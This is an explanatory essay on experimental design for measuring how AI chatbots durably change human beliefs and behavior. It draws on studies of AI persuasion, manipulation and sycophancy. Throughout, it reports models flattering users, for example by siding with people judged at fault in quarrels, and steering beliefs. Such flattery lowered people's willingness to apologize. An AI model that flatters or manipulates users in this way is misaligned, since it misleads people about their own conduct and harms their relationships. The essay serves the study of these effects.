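# Designing experiments with people that measure the lasting effects of AI on behavior

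## What a study of lasting influence has to measure

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from an enormous amount of text to reply to whatever a person types. People use them to look things up and write code, and also bring them health worries, political questions and family troubles, so the replies may change how people think and behave. Psychologists, political scientists, AI companies and government institutes now run experiments to find out how much. Much of this work concerns persuasion. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024) surveyed it across politics, marketing, public health, online shopping and charitable giving, and concluded that AI systems already matched or beat human persuaders in these areas. Far fewer researchers have tested whether the influence lasts,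 which is a harder question.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as an AI system getting someone to do, believe or feel something they would not have otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in establishing what the person would have done, believed or felt without the AI system.

### From a reply to a lasting act

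A woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister over who should look after their father, and the chatbot replies that she was right. She now feels surer of herself (a change of belief), decides not to apologize (an intention), and doesn't call on her sister's birthday (an act). Two months later she is still not calling, so the effect has lasted. The influence can fail at any of these steps. She may feel completely vindicated and apologize anyway, because their father is ill and somebody has to drive him to the hospital.

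Most experiments measure only what people believe or intend. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers mostly expose people to AI once and record a single result, such as an attitude straight afterwards or a voting intention. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, collected belief ratings right after the chat and acknowledges that it cannot distinguish a lasting change of mind from temporary compliance. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), young adults spent seven to ten minutes with AI-generated versions of their future selves. The study recorded what they intended to decide, but not what they went on to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments on quarrels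 later appeared in *Science*, also measured only what people said they were willing to do.

Studies measure different outcomes, which makes their results hard to combine. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled the seven studies that met their criteria. Some measured attitudes and others measured intentions or compliance rates, so the meta-analysis had to use whichever measure in each study came closest to a real change in belief or behavior. The reason is mostly practical. A rating scale is easy to add at the end of a chat, but learning whether a participant later called her sister requires reaching her again.

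### Why people have to take part

Testing the model without human participants would be even cheaper, and Gausen describes automated tests as the most common way to evaluate influence. Typically, one model tries to persuade another model that plays the user, and a program scores the result.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. If the tests measured the same thing, they would rank the models in roughly the same order. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.25, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the five most advanced models, the average agreement was zero. Refusals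 explain part of the disagreement. Some models decline to play a con artist, and a refusal earns no points, so a low score may reflect either a refusal or an inability to manipulate people.

Better tests could fix some of these problems, but they would still measure only text. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it swayed anyone's decision. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. They counted the manipulative cues in messages from the model Gemini 3 Pro. Separately, they measured how far people's beliefs about policy, finance and health moved, and whether people would commit themselves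 or their money. More frequent cues were not reliably associated with more change. So far, then, counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring how people respond.

Automated tests may still be useful, but only after experiments with people. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that once such experiments have linked a pattern in a model's replies to an effect on people, an inexpensive test for that pattern can replace the experiment.

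### Random assignment and the average effect

Nobody can observe what the woman would have done had the chatbot answered differently. Comparing her with women who never asked a chatbot doesn't solve this, because people who ask a chatbot about a family quarrel may already be lonelier, angrier or more stubborn than those who don't.

Random assignment lets researchers estimate a treatment's average effect on a group, though not its effect on any one person. A computer does the equivalent of tossing a coin to place each participant in either the treatment group, which gets the thing under test, or the control group, which gets whatever the researchers compare it with. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in everything, including traits like stubbornness, so a later gap larger than chance would produce must come from the treatment. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing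 returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a political message by an AI model, read one by a human, or read nothing before giving an opinion. They calculated a message's effect as the average opinion in the group that read it minus the average in the control group.

That subtraction estimates the average treatment effect. Write Y(1) for what a person would do with the treatment and Y(0) for what the same person would do without it. Then:

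average treatment effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] over all the people in question

Suppose 200 people have each quarrelled with a relative. A hundred of them talk to an AI that tells them they were right, and 40 of these call the relative within a week. Of the hundred in the control group, 50 call. The estimated average effect is 40% − 50% = −10 percentage points. It would be the same whether the AI stopped ten people from calling and had no effect on the others, or stopped thirty from calling and led twenty others to call.

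Percentage points and percent are easy to confuse. A fall from 50 to 40 callers in a hundred is a drop of ten percentage points, but it is also 20 percent fewer callers. The difference is larger for rare acts, where a fall from 2 in a hundred to 1 is one percentage point but 50 percent. On rating scales, the percentage also depends on how the scale is numbered. Cheng and colleagues report that a flattering AI lowered people's willingness to repair a real quarrel by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 10 percent. If the same seven boxes were numbered from 0 to 6, identical answers would give a drop of 12 or 13 percent.

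A different coin toss would have put different people in each group and given a somewhat different answer. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 percent of many repetitions of the study. With a hundred people per group, the interval around −10 points runs from about −24 to +4, so the data are consistent with either a large drop in calls or no drop. With a thousand per group and the same percentages, it runs from about −14 to −6, so zero is no longer plausible.

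To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often convert them to Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. If the control group rates its willingness to apologize at 5.0 on average, the treatment group at 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is −0.6 / 1.2 = −0.5. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, regardless of sign. These labels don't reflect how important the outcome is. A d of 0.2 on whether people take their heart medicine matters more than a d of 0.8 on how much they liked a chat.

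Cohen's d also lets us compare the size of an effect at one link of the chain with its size at the next. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, gathered 47 experiments that changed people's intentions. Intentions moved by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, review later work in which this drop varies widely. In 87 interventions that changed attitudes, attitudes moved by 0.47 and behavior by 0.38. In 11 experiments on physical exercise, intentions moved by 0.45 and exercise by 0.15.

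None of these experiments involved a modern chatbot, so halving an AI's effect on intentions would not be a reliable way to estimate its effect on behavior. Measuring only intentions can also lead a researcher to miss a change in behavior. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which intentions barely changed (d = 0.07) but behavior still changed by d = 0.20.

### Saying exactly which effect

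Before calculating an effect, researchers have to decide what quantity they want to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. It has five parts: the population (whose behavior), the treatment (what changes it), the comparison (what the other group gets), the outcome (what the researchers record) and the time (when they record it). Changing any part gives a different estimand, which may well have a different value.

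A sycophantic AI model affirms the user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it, for example by telling people they were right in a quarrel. Each row below describes something that a newspaper or an abstract could fairly call "the effect of sycophancy".

| Population | Treatment | Comparison | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on an online survey panel | Reading an AI reply that says the person in a written quarrel was right | Reading a reply that says the person was wrong | Rating of who was right, from 1 to 7 | Immediately |
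| Adults in the middle of a quarrel of their own | One talk about it with an affirming AI | No talk with an AI about it | Whether they contact the other person | Within four weeks |
| People who use a chatbot every week | A month with an affirming version of it | A month with the version they had before | How they handle a new quarrel, without AI | Two months after the month ends |

The answers could differ widely even if nobody made a mistake. On the survey panel, half the readers see a reply that criticizes the person in the story, so the gap between the groups includes the effect of criticism as well as flattery and will probably be large. People with a quarrel of their own who do not ask an AI will do something else instead, such as call a friend, and friends also tend to say that you were right. The affirming AI might then make no difference to who gets in touch with the other person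 in the quarrel. A month of praise might teach weekly users to discount it, or it might get them out of the habit of imagining the other side. A company cannot tell which of these will happen from ratings that survey participants gave on the spot.

### Three meanings of "lasting"

The time in an estimand deserves special care, because researchers use "lasting" for at least three things.

One thing to measure is how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. Researchers can assign people at random, have them talk once, and question them again weeks or months later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the conversation, in which 2,782 people rated their attitudes again. The AI had moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation, and 1.9 points remained at the follow-up (confidence interval 0.4 to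 3.3), about 14 percent of the original effect. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's remaining effect was on attitudes, and nobody had yet acted on it.

"Lasting" can also mean that effects build up with repeated use. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) discuss effects that grow, or appear at all, only as people keep talking to a model. A single conversation cannot reveal these effects, however long researchers wait afterwards, so they have to assign different kinds or amounts of AI use for weeks and measure people repeatedly. Mitchell and colleagues list several such trials. In one, researchers tracked loneliness over four weeks of chatting, and in another they tracked how people saw their relationships over three weeks of using sycophantic AI. Gausen describes a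 month-long trial with 3,500 people, who sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less.

A study that repeats conversations with AI also needs a comparison group without AI. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians each hold four weekly conversations with one of four AI models. This design can compare the models and track people's convictions from week to week, but because every participant talked to an AI, it can't show how those convictions would have changed without one.

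Finally, a change may remain after people stop using the AI. After a single conversation, testing for this is nearly the same as testing whether the change lasts over time, because the AI is gone once the chat ends. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people discussed twenty moral dilemmas with one of two AI models that had different moral outlooks, then came back later and judged the dilemmas alone. After months of regular use, the two need separate tests, because measurements of someone who still chats every day cannot separate the AI's current effect on her from a permanent change. Researchers have to have people stop using the AI, wait, and then test them without access to any AI.

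Following up later does not by itself test how people behave without AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed people about a year after a five-week trial of assigned AI use, and received responses from 69 of those assigned to use AI and 45 of the comparison group. The follow-up can show where the two groups ended up, but the trial controlled their AI use only during those five weeks.

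Suppose the effect of one conversation on the woman wears off within a week, but she has another every evening, and each one renews her sense of being wronged. When her subscription lapses, she calls her sister. Three teams of researchers could correctly report different results. Those who studied a single chat would report that the effect fades, and those who ran a month-long trial would report that it lasts as long as people keep chatting. A third team that tested people after the chatbot was gone would find no remaining effect.

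## Choosing what the AI is compared with

A headline such as "sycophantic AI makes people less willing to apologize" leaves out the control group, and the size of the effect can depend entirely on how the researchers chose it.

### One treated group, three effects

In the earlier example, people who had quarrelled with a relative were told by an AI that they were right, and 40 percent of them called the relative within a week. This time the researchers have three control groups, and every group is so large that chance differences between them are negligible.

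| Control group | Called, control | Called, affirming AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI that criticized them | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Talked to a neutral AI that set out both sides | 45% | 40% | −5 points |
| Did not talk to an AI | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

All three effects are correct. A company choosing between an affirming and a neutral version of its chatbot needs the −5. Someone who wonders whether people in a quarrel should avoid the affirming chatbot needs the zero. The −20 is the most striking effect, but it has less practical use because few companies would sell a chatbot that scolds its users.

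Now suppose the researchers had compared the affirming AI only with the critical one. They would know that 40 percent of people called after affirmation and 60 percent after criticism. If 60 percent would have called without either AI, the affirming AI caused the whole gap. If only 40 percent would have, the affirming AI had no effect and the critical one led more people to call. Adding participants would not show which explanation is right, because the researchers never measured how many people call without either AI.

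Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a non-sycophantic one in experiments on quarrels. They found a real difference in people's willingness to repair a quarrel, but Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) object in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that some of it may come from the non-sycophantic AI making people more conciliatory.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows how much this can matter. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. They first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, a computer then assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

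The ordinary AI raised 63 percent more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did, and did not differ detectably from no chat. A study comparing only the two chatbots would have made it look as if sycophancy drives people apart, even though neither chatbot widened the gap compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent predicted that AI advice would widen it. Dividing up $3 is not much like a personal quarrel, however, so the result may not carry over.

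### What each control isolates

Comparing AI users with a control group that doesn't use AI measures the effect of the whole experience, including the time it takes and the thinking it prompts. This can be more than the researchers want to measure. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial in which the AI groups held twelve conversations about personal problems, while the no-AI group only filled in the first and last surveys. Any difference could come from the AI or from going over one's problems twelve times. Asking the control group to write about the same problems for the same length of time would separate the two effects.

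The control group can talk to a chatbot about a neutral topic. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment in which some participants discussed gun control with a chatbot and the control group discussed owning dogs and cats. Both groups spend time typing to a chatbot, so novelty and boredom should affect them about equally, but only one group spends that time thinking about guns. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment, also includes a chatbot with no special instructions. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the results, standard models had no effect.

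Comparing an AI chat with static text that has the same slant isolates the effect of conversation. If the text influences people as much as the chat does, the back-and-forth adds nothing, and a rule aimed only at chatbots would miss equally effective leaflets. Google DeepMind used slanted information cards for this comparison in its manipulation study. The text has to match the chat in length and facts, which is difficult because every chat is different. One solution is to give each reader the arguments from another participant's chat. Comparing chats in some studies with text in others is a poor substitute, because other factors can also affect the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that results in the meta-analysis of seven persuasion studies varied with the model and the topic, as well as with whether the AI conversed or wrote a single message.

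Comparing an AI with one that has a different manner isolates the effect of the manner, provided that the second AI really is neutral. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues chose a neutral AI as their main comparison because challenging people may have effects of its own. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This seems inconsistent with the results of Cheng and colleagues. The milder control may explain the difference, though the two teams also asked different questions.

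An off-the-shelf AI has its own effects on behavior, so it isn't a neutral comparison. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "rising by two". After each guess, an AI supplied another sequence. Among people who got random even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 11.8 percent of those whose AI was told to be agreeable and 5.9 percent of those with the default GPT-5.1. If the researchers had compared only the agreeable AI with the default one, they would have concluded that agreeableness does no harm.

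### AI against expert persuaders

The realistic alternative to an AI is often a person, such as the fundraiser a charity would send if it didn't use a chatbot. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. A later version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, added a follow-up after several months.

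In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, from 0 to 100. The software randomly assigned each participant, on arrival, to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The human persuaders were online at the same time as the participants so that they could chat live. Participants exchanged text messages with the AI or human, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again.

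The researchers worked hard to find good opponents for the AI. They ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 laypeople and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them pick the policies, and paid them to prepare. Most of these debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour.

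| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against neutral chat | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

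The AI in the first experiment moved people about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, but under 5 points more than the debaters did. In the first two experiments, people matched with a human dropped out somewhat more often, but the AI still moved people more after a correction for this.

The experiments were single-blind, so the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Participants may have worked it out anyway, because a human debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI's lead may therefore partly reflect how people feel about arguing with a machine.

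The researchers also tested an AI held to the debaters' pace, with about 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Whether AI out-argues a champion debater depends on whether speed and length count as part of the AI. They do for a campaign buying a chatbot, but they confound the comparison for a psychologist who wants to know whether the AI picks better arguments.

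The fourth experiment compared 18 canvassers, from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence (11.3 to 23.1) and the canvassers by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8). The paper describes the AI as nearly three times as effective, but the canvassers' effect is so uncertain that the true ratio could be under two or far above three. The difference of 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1) is a more reliable figure than the ratio.

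Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. He estimates that AI's persuasive ability outside the lab is between a median person's and a median professional's. I would add that canvassers usually talk to people face to face, whereas here they had to type.

### Changing how the AI behaves

The easiest way to vary an AI's manner is to change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Conlon and Schwardmann used two prompts that were identical except that one told the chatbot to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". This method works on the newest commercial models, and anyone can read exactly what changed. A neutral manner is harder to produce, because models tend to affirm users by default. Ibrahim and colleagues had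 the model write a reply and then used a second step to remove any validating phrases.

Prompts have two weaknesses: they give only rough control over how strong a trait is, and users can talk the model out of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, avoided both with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They wanted to vary how hard an AI tries to befriend its user. From thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one reserved, they trained a vector that makes the friendly kind more likely when added and the reserved kind more likely when subtracted:

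new activations = old activations + λ × vector

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the model is steered. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and the researchers used five values from −1 to +1 in their month-long trial. In a test with simulated users who asked the AI to change its manner halfway through, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale and steered models by less than 0.25. However, that test used values of ±1.5, which are stronger than any in the trial.

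Steering requires access to a model's internals, so Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A steering vector can also change traits other than the intended one. The model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9 percent at the lowest dose tested to 88.6 percent at the highest, so any effect of the "friendly" AI may be partly due to flattery.

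Researchers can instead compare two real versions of a product, such as the current model and its planned successor. This is the most direct test for a release decision, since it covers exactly what users would get. But the two versions will probably differ in knowledge, reply length and much else, so the test can show that the new version changes behavior but not why.

A purpose-built variant makes the cause clearer, but people may never encounter such an AI outside the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their ordinary AI was about as sycophantic as the average model, but their more sycophantic one was far more sycophantic than those on the market. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models in a similar way and found that the median model released in 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. Results at a dose of 1 therefore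 describe a much pushier companion than most people had. Both comparisons rest on single replies, and a model may behave differently an hour into a conversation.

### Checking what participants received

A manipulation check tests whether participants got the treatment the researchers intended. Without one, a null result in a study of AI flattery is hard to interpret, because the flattery may have had no effect or the AI may not have flattered anyone.

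Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models before the study, had another model judge a sample of the actual conversations, and asked participants how validating or challenging their AI had been. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a tested questionnaire for asking participants. People rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than ones built not to be (d = 2.32), which shows only that they noticed the difference. They also rated the sycophantic chatbots as more excited (d = 0.46), and that could have effects of its own.

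Participants' ratings alone are not enough to show whether an AI is slanted, since Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased. Conlon and Schwardmann measured slant from the transcripts instead. They listed 201 considerations that bear on the thirty decisions and had a model mark which ones came up in each of about 10,000 conversations, with human raters checking a sample. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it favored the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic AI was 59 points more likely.

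Researchers can also check a treatment during the study and adjust it to keep it on target. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed instructions about message length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target length every day. For example, if the goal is an average of 51 words and the first half of the sample has averaged 57, the target for the second half becomes 45.

Researchers need to record which version of a model they used. "ChatGPT" is a product name, and the company can change the model behind it even in the middle of a trial. Ibrahim and colleagues give the dated version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, along with the prompts and the settings that control the randomness and length of replies. Even these details may not be enough to repeat the study, because a company can withdraw an old version. Researchers who use an open model such as Llama can avoid this problem by keeping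 a copy of the model.

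## Choosing the situation: imagined, remembered or current

In studies of advice, researchers either give participants a problem or have them bring one. A hypothetical scenario, or vignette, is a written situation that participants imagine themselves in. A recalled scenario is a real event from a participant's past. Researchers can also recruit people whose problem is still going on, like the woman who has not yet called her sister.

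Cheng and colleagues used imagined quarrels in two experiments and recalled ones in a third, where flattery had a much smaller effect. The experiments differed in too many other ways for us to conclude that vignettes exaggerate the effect by a factor of about two.

### Flattery in three experiments

The researchers first measured how often AI models side with their users. Across 11 models, the AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of test cases consisted of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether they were at fault. Voters had found the poster at fault in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

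Four such disputes became the vignettes for study 2a (804 participants) and study 2b (801). In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant imagined being the person who had posted about the dispute, then read a single reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they were not. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things by apologizing, making amends or changing something about themselves.

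Study 2a also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and in study 2b the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Neither change detectably affected people's ratings of how right they were or their willingness to repair.

The 800 people in study 3 recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o in an eight-turn live chat. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

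| Experiment | Situation | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a | Imagined, one written reply | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Study 2b | Imagined, one written reply | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Study 3 | Recalled, eight-turn chat | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

These differences are all between an affirming AI and a critical one, measured on scales from 1 to 7. The experiments had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. In their messages to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read affirmation. Writing such a message is closer to real behavior than giving a rating, though apologizing to an imaginary person has no real consequences.

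### Why the smaller effect is hard to interpret

Participants in study 3 typed to a live model instead of reading one reply, and the survey took them 20 minutes instead of 12. Their disputes were also milder, because Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, such as visiting an ex's art show without telling one's partner, or leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party. It is easier for an AI to criticize a user who has clearly done something wrong. In study 3 the AI also had only the participant's side of the story, whereas the Reddit posts at least contained enough information for voters to decide that the poster was in the wrong.

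The participants differed too. The researchers recruited 1,713 people for study 3 but turned away the 881 who had not experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples. People who readily recall such a conflict may be more quarrelsome than others, or more honest about their conflicts.

Dividing each difference in the table by its percentage gives the rough average for each group:

| | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
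|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, after criticism | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Feeling in the right, after affirmation | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Willingness to repair, after criticism | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Willingness to repair, after affirmation | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

After affirmation, people felt about equally right in all three experiments. The effect on this rating was smaller in study 3 because criticized participants conceded less about their own quarrels. For willingness to repair, most of the difference between study 3 and the other two was among affirmed participants. If people simply exaggerated their answers when imagining a conflict, both groups should have been closer to the middle on both ratings in study 3. People in study 3 may also have started out with a better opinion of their own conduct, which would fit their milder disputes.

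### A two-by-two design

To find out how much of the drop comes from imagining, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. Everyone could begin by describing a quarrel of their own, so that the screening removes the same kinds of people from every group. A computer would then assign each person either their own quarrel or another participant's, and either a single reply to read or an eight-turn chat. In each of the four combinations, half the participants would get an affirming AI and half a critical one. Since the imagined quarrels are other participants' real ones, the topics and degree of fault would be about the same for people dealing with their own quarrel and people imagining someone else's.

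Suppose affirmation lowered willingness to repair by these (invented) amounts:

| | One written reply | Eight-turn chat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's quarrel, imagined | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Own quarrel, recalled | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Imagining the quarrel makes the effect 0.3 points larger in either format, and reading a single reply makes it 0.4 points larger for either kind of quarrel. A researcher with only the top left and bottom right cells, which is roughly what Cheng and colleagues had, would see a gap of 0.7 points and could not tell how much of it came from each factor. The full design would also show whether the two factors interact. For instance, people might treat a stranger's quarrel as a reading exercise when they see one reply, but get absorbed in it over eight turns.

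Independent readers could also judge who was at fault in each account, so that researchers could compare clear-cut cases with ambiguous ones. Another group of participants could read a single reply as long as the whole chat, to separate the effect of length from the effect of conversation. The full design needs many participants because it compares effects with one another, and each effect is already an uncertain difference between two groups.

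### Imagined quarrels

The great advantage of vignettes is that researchers can give everyone the same situation, change a single sentence in the AI's reply, and know that nothing else has changed. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), for example, participants read about work and personal conflicts, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels of validation, and rated the reply and how much they trusted the AI. The five levels would be much harder to keep distinct in live chats, where the model responds to whatever people type.

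Participants have nothing at stake in an imagined situation, however, and may struggle to picture themselves in it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' vignettes, participants with an average age of 38 had to imagine being a 15-year-old girl who tells her mother that her aunt raised her. In another, they were a parent who spends about $15,000 on Christmas presents for each of three children. Most people have opinions about how such a parent should behave, but they may not know what they would do in her place.

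### Remembered quarrels

A remembered quarrel involves a real person whose opinion the participant may still care about. But people tend to remember what they said better than what the other person said. They also know how the quarrel ended, so if a friend forgave them the next day, the offense looks small in hindsight. When a researcher asks for an example, participants may pick one that is easy to tell and doesn't make them look too bad.

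If participants choose their quarrel before they use the AI, random assignment spreads these distortions evenly over both groups. The comparison between the groups is then fair, but it covers only the kind of quarrel people are willing to describe to a researcher.

A quarrel that is already settled causes a different problem, because there is little left to repair. Suppose 40 percent of participants made up with the other person long ago, and the AI cannot change their answers. If affirmation lowers willingness to repair by 0.8 points among everyone else, the average drop is 0.48. Asking people to recall a quarrel can therefore understate the effect on current ones. This is another reason not to assume that study 3 gives the true value and the vignettes exaggerate it. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking when the quarrel happened, whether it is over, and whether the two people are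 still in touch. They can also have participants rate their own conduct before the chat begins.

Recalled quarrels are fairly easy to collect in large numbers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,800 people discuss a personal dispute with a sycophantic AI in an eight-turn chat. Participants saw either no label above the chat, a notice that the chatbot was not human, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning plus a statement of the harms of sycophancy. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

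### Problems that are still going on

When a participant's problem is still unresolved, researchers can find out later what the participant did about it. If a woman is in the middle of a quarrel with her sister, for example, they can ask her at the end of the month whether she has called her sister, who may be willing to confirm the answer. They can't do this with an imagined quarrel or one that ended last year.

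*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session on people who were going through a breakup. A month later, among the 173 people who responded, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the treatment group and by 7.3 points in the control group (d = −0.26). Without a control group, the chatbot's effect would have looked nearly four times as large. Before-and-after comparisons are especially misleading for current problems, which often get better or worse by themselves. The study measured a feeling, but the same design could measure an act, such as contacting the former partner.

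Participants can also report new conflicts as they happen. In *SpeakSoftly* (2026), couples first argued in simulated sessions, on topics they had listed themselves, while an AI suggested gentler wording. For the next four weeks, they could open the same tool whenever they felt a real conflict starting, and they filled in a questionnaire on the day of each one. Same-day reporting leaves little time for hindsight, but the couples chose which conflicts to bring and could leave out private ones. The researchers analyzed only people who had completed three such discussions, one with each version of the tool. This excluded couples who rarely fight or who stopped using the tool after one bad discussion.

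Using participants' current problems also raises an ethical difficulty. Cheng and colleagues told participants right after study 3 that the experimenters had assigned the AI's opinion and that it was not a judgment of them. If the outcome being measured is a phone call three weeks later, explaining this immediately may remove the effect under study, but delaying the explanation leaves people acting on bad advice about someone they love. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people assigned to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions, and suggest that discussing conflicts with it may have made them think less of the people involved. Comparing an affirming AI with a neutral one on minor quarrels is easier to defend than telling people in a failing marriage that they have done nothing wrong.

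### How well hypothetical choices match real ones

Other fields have compared imagined choices with real ones for decades, and choices in vignettes sometimes match real ones well. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) reports the most relevant test. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let residents vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with details such as each applicant's age, sex, origin and education. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands.

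In 2014 the researchers showed invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities, using five different formats. The best format was a table that showed two applicants side by side and let participants accept or reject each one. The estimates from this format of how much each characteristic mattered were within 2 percentage points of the real votes on average, and the largest error was 9 points. They matched the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, though people might have been expected to hide this prejudice in a survey.

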